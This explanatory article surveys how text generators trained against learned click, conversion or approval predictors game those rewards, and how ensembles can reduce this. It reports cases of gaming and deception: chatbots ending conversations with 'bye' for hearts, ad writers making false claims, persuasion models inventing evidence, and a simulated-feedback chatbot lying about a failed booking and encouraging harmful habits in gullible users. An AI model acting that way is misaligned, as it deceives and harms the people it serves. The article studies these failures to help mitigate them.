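A generator that imitated the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of puzzles correctly. When Pang and colleagues trained a generator against the predictor, the average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. Only 0.1% of correct answers end in 7. Raising that share to 85% takes about 5.4 nats of KL divergence, even if nothing else about the output changes. The training included a KL penalty, but the researchers set its strength to give the highest reward because they wanted to show the failure clearly. The experiment therefore shows how bad the outcome can get but doesn't measure how often it happens.

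The 500 wrong labels did so much damage because they all had the same feature. If they had been scattered at random over a million grids, the predictor would probably have learned nothing from them.

Chance can also make a rare phrase look effective in click data. Suppose 10,000 phrases have no effect on clicks, and each appears in three comparisons between otherwise equal ads. About one in eight of them, or 1,250, will be in the winning ad all three times. Running each comparison for longer doesn't help, because one of two equal ads still has to come out ahead. Held-out accuracy won't reveal such rare phrases either. To find out whether a generator has picked up such a phrase, a company would have to test the phrase again on new readers.

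### Real correlations that mislead

Pang and colleagues trained a predictor on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the mistakes. The predictor scored each word by how likely it was to be free of error. The experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), presumably because it is hard to get an ellipsis wrong. After training with this predictor as the reward, the translation model put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or lower in every run.

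In another run, the model kept inserting the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the data but had been accepted by the experts about 95% of the time. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. In a different run, it kept inserting "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers suppress particular words, the model will overuse others, or exploit features that are harder to notice. The same could happen with the Microsoft researchers' list of penalised phrases for Bing ads.

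An advertising equivalent is the word "affordable" in the titles of cheap holiday homes. An obvious remedy is to give the predictor the price as an extra input, so that it doesn't attribute the effect of the price to the word. Loghmani tried this in the simulation with sports headlines, where the team's popularity was the confounder. In the easier version, adding popularity to the predictor's input text raised the average sentiment of the generated headlines from 0.73 to 0.80. In the version where sad news drew bigger audiences, sentiment stayed at 0.49, the same as with no correction. So a predictor can have the confounder among its inputs and still attribute the confounder's effect to the text.

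### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

The best-documented case in a live product is Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained it to get more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. Both figures are adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they don't show that replies that earn hearts make people return, because people who enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

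Han and colleagues trained a predictor on a million replies, including 100,000 that had received a heart. Its input included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On later conversations, it ranked a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often replies received hearts. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the predictor performs once a model has trained against it.

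They then trained three new versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from expert ratings and 0.3 to a safety reward. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training repeatedly sampled four replies to a prompt and updated the model on the selected one, with a KL penalty. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

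| Weight on predicted hearts | Average predicted heart score | Live hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the higher one (19% to 37%). Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale with no natural zero, so the direction of the change means more than the percentages.

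The rise in "bye" came from the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The goodbye was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but the predictor also scored replies higher for the word itself. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. The version with a weight of 0.3 answered a series of gibberish messages by repeatedly saying goodbye. The researchers did not see such repetition at a weight of 0.1.

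The predictor's inputs included the earlier turns of the conversation, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye belongs at the end. It evidently didn't learn this well enough, much as Loghmani's predictor didn't learn enough about the popularity of the teams.

"Bye" accounts for only a small part of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, about 20,800 more replies per million contained the word. If each of them was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have accounted for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a change of tone, as the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

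Ending conversations early could raise the rate of hearts in another way, because Meta counted hearts per reply. A user who gives one heart in ten replies has a rate of 10%. If the chatbot ends the conversation after five replies and the user still gives one heart, the rate doubles even though the user is no happier. Han and colleagues report only the rate per reply, not hearts per user, which would have shown whether this happened.

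The predictor also appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users give hearts to answers they perceive as correct, and a confident mistake can look correct, so even a perfect predictor of hearts might reward some false answers. The predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. In their tests, the share of unsafe replies still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% with either weight.

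The live results mainly show metric mismatch, because users gave more hearts to a chatbot that scored lower on helpfulness and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, compared with actual rises of 9.7% and 28%, and both predictions lie within the confidence intervals. The comparison is rough, because hearts were far more common in the predictor's training data than in real use, but it gives no clear sign that the predictor overstated the gain. Some individual replies probably also resulted from predictor errors. A goodbye in answer to gibberish is very unlikely to have received many hearts, though only heart counts for those replies could confirm this.

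### Text outside the training data

The remaining cause in Pang and colleagues' account is covariate shift, which means that the predictor has to score kinds of text that were missing from its training data. They trained a summariser against a predictor of whether a summary is faithful to a group of news articles. The predictor was 79% accurate, but the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. After the summariser was trained, more than 90% of its outputs were no longer than two tokens. Such a short summary can hardly contradict an article, and the predictor had no training examples showing that it is useless.

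A learned reward can fail to penalize repetition in the same way. Pang and colleagues also trained a translation model against BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality learned from expert ratings. Only 0.02% of the rated translations were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. Among translations of long passages, highly repetitive ones averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7 and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. As training raised the score, the translations of long passages became more repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty. A similar lack of repetitive examples may explain why AdLlama's texts became repetitive late in training, since advertisers rarely run repetitive ads.

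*Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a system for writing sensational headlines for Chinese news. Its predictor learned to distinguish headlines that had drawn many comments on Tencent News from headlines written by a summarisation model. The predictor agreed with human judges on 65% of 100 test headlines, where guessing would give 50%. A generator trained with the predictor's score as its reward produced "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which the predictor scored at 0.99996 out of 1.

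The choice of training data probably contributed. All the unsensational examples came from one summarisation model, so the predictor could do well in training just by detecting that model's style. A garbled headline resembles neither that model's output nor anything a journalist would publish, and the training data included no garbled text.

Xu and colleagues dealt with this by also training the model to imitate human headlines, with more weight on imitation where the human headline was already sensational. At first reinforcement learning had about 76% of the weight on average, and unnatural phrases still appeared. They disappeared when the researchers removed the least sensational headlines from the training set, which gave imitation more weight. Paid judges then called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. The garbled headline is so bad that it is safe to call it a predictor error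 even without a live test. The readable headlines are harder to classify, because nobody measured whether they drew more comments or clicks.

### Baidu's ad writer

Wang and colleagues at Baidu describe RELATE, a system that writes search ads in Chinese. It has both a live result and a published ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with different parts left out. RELATE starts from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and 400,000 real examples of search queries and selling points. For each example, the generator writes five ads, and GRPO compares their rewards.

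The reward combines predicted CTCVR with measures of the text's structural quality, semantic quality and diversity. Structural quality covers length and format. Semantic quality covers relevance to the product, factual correctness and the risk of exaggerated or misleading claims. The diversity measure penalizes each sequence of two to ten tokens that the generator uses too often. The researchers added these parts one at a time and compared the results after 150 training steps.

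| Rewards used in training | Predicted CTCVR | Structural quality | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural quality only | 0.128% | 0.937 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted CTCVR | 0.450% | 0.834 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.824 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.812 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| + penalties on individual tokens (full RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

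Adding the predictor to the reward raised predicted CTCVR to 3.5 times its previous level. Diversity fell by more than half, so the generator was repeating the same expressions. Semantic quality fell by a quarter, meaning more of the ads were irrelevant, wrong or risky, although the published figures don't separate the three. In the shoe shop example, the generator would put "free delivery" in every ad, including ads for shops that charge for it.

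The diversity reward restored variety, but semantic quality fell slightly further, to 0.621. Semantic quality recovered only when it was rewarded directly, which cut predicted CTCVR from 0.320% to 0.184%. The last step kept the same rewards but applied the penalties for risky words and overused expressions to the tokens responsible instead of the whole ad, which recovered a little of that loss.

Full RELATE kept only about a quarter of the predicted gain. Some of the lost gain may have been real, because extra rewards also slow learning on each one, and predicted CTCVR might have risen further after step 150. The diversity score of 0.965 is also weaker evidence of diversity than it looks, because Baidu measured diversity with the same formula it used as a reward.

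In a live test, RELATE's CTCVR was 9.19% higher than that of an older production model. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only to imitate successful ads was 5.25% above the same baseline. If the two figures are comparable, RELATE's advantage over imitation was about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant but give no confidence interval. Baidu's compliance screening passed 73% of the older model's ads, 83% of the imitation model's and 94% of RELATE's. In blind comparisons of 300 pairs, human judges preferred RELATE's ad to the imitation model's in 49% of cases and thought it worse in 9%.

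Baidu reports no live test of the version with 0.450%, so we don't know how much of that figure was real. Most of it was probably predictor error. The figure implies that a change of wording more than tripled the share of impressions leading to a purchase, while the live gains reported for AdLlama, Alibaba's product titles and RELATE itself were all below 10%. Some of the gain could still have been real and harmful, because exaggerated claims can bring in real sales. The deployed system's live gain shows that the predictor contains useful information, at least for ads that also meet the other requirements.

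The live test counted conversions, which don't measure whether the ads served the people who clicked on them. Wang and colleagues give three example ads, all answering health questions. For a search about a type of hair loss, the older kind of ad had the title "What Causes Seborrheic Alopecia? Are There Effective Solutions?", while RELATE wrote "What to Do About Seborrheic Alopecia? Science-Based Treatment Brings Hope". RELATE's weight-loss ad also appeals to science in its title, and its ad about short-sighted children urges parents to "seize the critical window". Three hand-picked ads are too few to show a pattern, but a conversion predictor would be expected to favour appeals to hope and urgency.

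### Headlines and suggested questions

The most extreme change in a single word among these cases is the spread of "shocking" through generated headlines, reported in *From What Works to Why It Works*. Sudhir (2026), presenting related work on the same Upworthy tests in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reports that ordinary DPO training made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. A few words came to dominate the vocabulary, and the rarer words disappeared.

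Confounding is a less likely explanation here than it was for Meta's goodbyes, because Upworthy randomly assigned readers to the competing headlines. "Shocking" may well have raised clicks in the tests where it appeared. But each test changed the headline of one story while the rest of the site stayed the same, so it couldn't measure what happens when nearly half of all headlines use the word, including headlines for stories that aren't shocking. A generator that uses the word this often can make a correct prediction wrong, partly because repetition can tire readers. Wang and colleagues at Baidu call this text fatigue and say that repeatedly showing people the same ad lowers both CTR and CTCVR.

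Neither account includes a live test of the "shocking" headlines, so they could result from predictor error, metric mismatch or both. Human evaluators compared them with headlines from a generator that had also received tested explanations of why headlines attract readers, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist. They preferred the guided headlines 38% of the time and the unguided ones 31.5% of the time. These are stated preferences, which can differ from what people click on. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve the headlines on every measure, which fits Pang and colleagues' suspicion about suppressing particular words.

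It is also unclear whether a much better headline predictor would prevent the problem. Jung and An suggest that a model like theirs could serve as a reward for a generator, but they say this use is untested.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, describe a ByteDance system that suggests questions for chatbot users to ask next. They trained a reward model on user preferences, added rule-of-thumb rewards to reduce reward hacking, and used a form of regularisation aimed at text outside the training distribution. In live tests the click-through rate rose by 34%. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole increased clicks, so predictor error can't have dominated. It doesn't rule out metric mismatch, because an intriguing suggestion can attract a click and still lead to an answer that is no use to the user.

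In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) trained a generator of suggested questions with a version of DPO that gives weight to predicted click rates. They refined the click predictor and the generator together over several rounds, so the predictor was updated as the generator's texts changed. In experiments on two real-world tasks, their system beat the alternatives on click-through rate, relevance and diversity. By contrast, relevance and diversity fell when Baidu trained its ad writer on predicted CTCVR with only structural checks. Min and colleagues had also built diversity into the training objective, though, so the better results can't be attributed to the updated predictor alone.

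## When real clicks rise and the outcome is worse

Even a perfect click predictor would score the shoe shop's false free-delivery ad above an honest one if readers believed the promise. Readers decide whether to click from what the ad says and find out about the delivery charge afterwards, so the click rate doesn't measure whether the shop keeps its promise.

### After the purchase

Conversions come later than clicks, but often before the customer knows the truth. Suppose the shoe shop's customers overlook the charge at checkout and notice it later on a bank statement. Half of them return the shoes, compared with one in ten of those who saw the plain ad. The shop earns $40 on each pair that a customer keeps, loses $15 on each return and pays the platform 50 cents per click. The table shows the results of 100,000 impressions of each text.

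| | Plain text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Purchases | 100 | 150 |
| CTCVR | 0.100% | 0.150% |
| Shop's profit before returns | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Returns | 10 | 75 |
| Purchases kept | 90 | 75 |
| Shop's profit after returns | $2,450 | $375 |
| Platform's income from clicks | $1,000 | $1,500 |

The false text gets more clicks and more first purchases, and until the returns arrive the shop seems to earn 50% more from it. Once they arrive, the shop has sold fewer shoes and lost most of its profit. The platform, which is often the company that trains the generator, earns an extra $500 whether or not buyers keep the shoes.

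Conversion rates usually ignore refunds, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out. They studied display ads in Alibaba's Taobao app and predicted a net conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to a purchase without a refund:

$$\text{net conversion rate} = P(\text{purchase}\mid\text{click})\times\big(1-P(\text{refund}\mid\text{purchase})\big).$$

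For the shoe shop, this rate is 4.5% with the plain text and 2.5% with the false one. Multiplying each rate by the text's CTR gives 0.090% and 0.075% of impressions, which correctly ranks the plain text higher.

Platforms want to keep their predictors up to date, but refunds can come weeks after the purchase. Recent clicks can therefore be mislabeled, as failures if the customer buys later or as successes if the customer later gets a refund. In one analysis, Luo and colleagues counted purchases within three days of the click and refunds within six. A customer who first notices the delivery charge on a monthly bank statement may ask for a refund after that window, and the purchase would still count as a success.

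In the Taobao data, products with higher conversion rates mostly had lower refund rates, which is encouraging for using conversions as a reward. But refunds rose again in the group with the highest conversion rates, above 80%. Both findings come from comparing different products, so they don't show whether more persuasive text for the same product leads to more refunds.

Even complete refund data would miss customers who feel cheated but keep the shoes, and those who never come back. The data would also be very noisy. A test needs about 3,800 impressions of each text to have an 80% chance of detecting that the false ad gets more clicks, but about 575,000 to have the same chance of detecting that it leads to fewer kept purchases.

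### Training on simulated buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a language model becomes less honest when it learns to win over an audience. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

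The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts and picked one to buy from, vote for or like. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learned to imitate the texts that most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' comments on both texts. In both methods, the simulated audience takes the place of a separate click predictor, since it scores texts without showing them to real people.

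El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The table gives the figures behind these percentages for the sales and social media tasks. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o flagged which texts contained deceptive marketing or disinformation.

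| Task and model | Training | Win rate | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
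| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 6.3% is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate. It doesn't measure extra sales, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. The 14.0% is a relative increase in the share of flagged pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised the share of flagged pitches by only 5.7%.

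The evidence for the 14.0% is weak. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on each model's pitches. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run.

The social media result for Qwen is much firmer. The share of posts flagged nearly tripled, rising by about 31 per thousand, and the three runs agreed closely. But for Llama, flagged posts became less common as engagement rose. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any extra customers. The results therefore don't show a fixed trade-off between honesty and popularity.

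A second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, gave similarly mixed results. Flagged sales pitches increased for both models and both training methods, but flagged social media posts increased only for Qwen with text feedback, by 77%.

A post counted as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o found a number or quantitative claim in it that was missing from the article, such as 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78. A false statement without a number would pass. The sales check tested whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as testing whether its claims were true. The checker agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches. In one example of the problem, a pitch advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product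 description never mentions silicone.

The main objection is that both the buyers and the judge were language models. GPT-4o-mini may respond to features of a pitch that don't sway people, and real shoppers might recognize a false claim or check it. El and Zou partly answered this by asking people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation.

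That is decent evidence that simulated preferences can carry over to people, though the result is less certain than 925 choices would suggest, because they came from only 38 participants judging 49 products. It doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because of their false claims. No one in the experiment, human or simulated, received a product and had the chance to be disappointed. Their choices are like clicks in this respect, so we can't tell from them what would happen to returns.

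In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with stronger training. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

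After 100 steps of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised a sceptical juror's probability from a starting point of 10% by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.49 before training. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when trying to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on. Honest logical arguments were also associated with larger changes of mind, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics more than halved their use, but made the models considerably less persuasive.

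This supports El and Zou's general conclusion but doesn't address the objection about simulated buyers. Wei and colleagues used the same language model to play the juror and to identify which tactics the prosecutor used.

### Learning whom to mislead

In an earlier simulation, a model learned to mislead only some of its users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

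In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. It learned this without being told outright that these users were gullible. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

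Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, not how common they are. Later work has supported parts of the result. Studies by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues also found more false claims after training on simulated approval. When Meta trained its chatbot on real users' heart reactions, the chatbot received more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness and sent the unwanted "bye" messages. Meta's results are averages, so they are weak evidence of how the chatbot treated a small group of users.

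An ad generator can target susceptible readers only if it knows something about them. One that sees just the shoe shop's landing page has to make the same promise to everybody. OpenAI's automatic ad text can adapt to the conversation or the user's interests, and a generator could use that information to target susceptible readers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI's system does this. Such targeting would be hard to find in a random audit. If a generator misled only 2% of readers, a random sample of 100 ads would usually include just one to three misleading ones, and 13% of the time it would include none.

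### What real audiences learn

People who click on disappointing ads may click less in future. Researchers at Google call this ads blindness. It is hard to measure in an ordinary A/B test because clicks depend on both the ads people see now and what they learned from earlier ads.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the immediate effect of ads on clicks from the effect of what users learn over time. They showed different ads to two randomly chosen groups, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also drew a new random group each day, showed it the experimental ads for that day only, and compared it with the people who had been seeing those ads all along.

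Users' willingness to click changed gradually and settled at a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the change to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of its landing page. Acting on the research, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and for business.

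These randomised experiments on real users are strong evidence that bad ads reduce later clicks. They varied which ads people saw and how many, not the wording of individual ads. However, text that promises something the landing page doesn't offer makes an ad less relevant to that page.

An advertiser's own results would barely show this harm. Suppose 3,000 people click on the false shoe ad. Each would otherwise have clicked on 50 more ads over the next year, but the disappointment makes them click on 2% fewer. That is 3,000 lost clicks, three times as many as the false promise gained, and nearly all of them would have gone to other advertisers. The website that shows the ad can lose visits too. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* describes three natural experiments covering 10 million people, in which visitors avoided Yahoo's front page after it showed them intrusive ads.

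Click-bait is the best-known example of a mismatch between the clicks a headline gets and what readers want. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined it as a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got many clicks, so Facebook's ranking system showed them to more people. Yet in a survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

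Facebook began to use two further signals in its ranking: whether people spent time on the article or came straight back, and how many clicks a post got compared with likes and comments. Digiday objected at the time that the first signal could lower the ranking of publishers who inform their readers quickly. The measures evidently didn't eliminate click-bait, since Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook was introducing another change very similar to the one from 2014.

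*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook switched off several quality measures in its ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. The measures against click-bait and against pages that exist mainly to show ads made the most difference. After one month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

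YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

Such reversals are unusual. Experts from 15 online platforms, at the workshop that led to the paper by Sigerson and colleagues, mostly agreed that short and long tests show effects in the same direction. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make more interesting papers. But they named changes to content quality as an exception, and a generator that learns to write clickbait makes such a change. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, and even AdLlama's ten weeks might be too short to detect a loss like Facebook's.

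Some short-term measures predict whether users will return better than clicks do. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were the best predictors, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading. The data were observational, so rewarding a generator for saves might not bring more users back.

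### When choices are good evidence

Clicks and purchases are still real choices, and clearer text can lead to more of them. If the shoe shop does offer free delivery, saying so brings in more customers and tells them something useful. A higher CTR can also mean that people find what they want with less searching. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that personalised recommendations raised CTR by 14.5% on a news site. Each reader saw 11.7% fewer impressions and clicked slightly more. That gain came from choosing articles for each reader rather than rewriting headlines, and the test lasted only 34 days.

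Two sets of field experiments suggest that using language models can increase sales without increasing returns. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments with millions of users at a large online retailer. Depending on how the retailer used generative AI, the effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse.

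*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Its training favoured replies that had come before a purchase or other progress towards one, so it is closer to a generator trained for conversions. Revenue per visitor, net of refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without it, and complaints did not increase. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of those from a chatbot based on GPT-5.2.

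Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. Surprisingly, revenue per visitor with Javo was 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 chatbot but only 10.0% higher than with no chatbot, which would mean that the GPT-5.2 chatbot reduced revenue by about 6%.

Javo's good record doesn't show that selling makes a model honest, either. Its training included 34,000 examples of keeping to the shop's terms and product information, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01) but succeeded less often on a test of handling retail tasks within a shop's policies (58%, compared with 73%).

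Losing customers can discourage an advertiser from misleading them, but this depends on how many find out and what they do about it. The shoe shop's false text becomes less profitable than the plain one once about a quarter of its buyers return their shoes. If only 20% do, the shop still makes more from the false text ($2,850) than from the plain one ($2,450).

Repeat business can reverse that result. If each customer who keeps the shoes after seeing the plain ad brings in another $20 of profit later, and each one who keeps them after seeing the false ad brings in another $4, the plain ad earns $4,250 in total and the false ad $3,330. A shop that depends on regular customers therefore has good reason to drop the false ad, unlike a shop that sells to tourists who will never return or one whose customers never notice the charge.

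The shop also has to know which ad caused the loss. That is harder if the platform writes different versions for different readers, because the shop may not know which promise a complaining customer saw. Even if the shop finds the false ad and stops it, the ad's 3,000 clicks still count toward the generator's reward. Unless the platform accounts for returns and complaints in the reward, the generator can make the same promise for the next shop.

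## Ensembles and conservative objectives

Adding returns and complaints to the reward would give the generator a better target, but the platform would have to predict those too, and training would again favour texts whose predicted scores are too high. Several methods reduce this risk without new data, mostly by giving less weight to high scores that have little support in the existing data. These methods address only predictor error, not metric mismatch.

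### Combining several predictors

An ensemble is a group of predictors trained for the same task. The company trains the same kind of model several times, with different random starting values, a different order of examples or different data. Every member scores every text, and a rule turns the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ into one reward. Common rules are the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the spread:

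$$\bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward falls when those scores differ. The table applies the rules to three ads for the shoe shop, with $\lambda=1$ and made-up click rates in percent.

| Text | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
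|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| B | 3.0, 6.5, 7.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| False promise of free delivery | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

B beats A on the mean, but A ranks first under the other two rules because one member gives B only 3.0%. The false promise beats both under every rule because every member gives it the same score, which leaves nothing to deduct.

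Agreement between ensemble members means the score didn't depend much on chance events in training, but the score can still be wrong. If well-known shops wrote most of the free-delivery ads in the log, three predictors trained on that log will all overrate the phrase "free delivery".

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) subtract a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty relative to the score depends on the units. With scores in percent and $\lambda=0.5$, text B falls from 5.5 to 3.9 and narrowly loses to A. With scores as fractions (0.055 instead of 5.5), the penalty almost vanishes and B wins easily. A company would have to retune $\lambda$ whenever it changed the scale of its predictor.

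Pairwise predictors in an ensemble need their scores centred, because their training loss stays the same if one member adds 10 to every score for a product. Taking the minimum across members would then leave that member out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps all members' scores centred near zero. Predictors that output a click rate don't need this penalty.

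### Experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed, which is roughly how often human judges disagree. Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data, differing only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

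In the main experiments, the proxies had 44 million parameters. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

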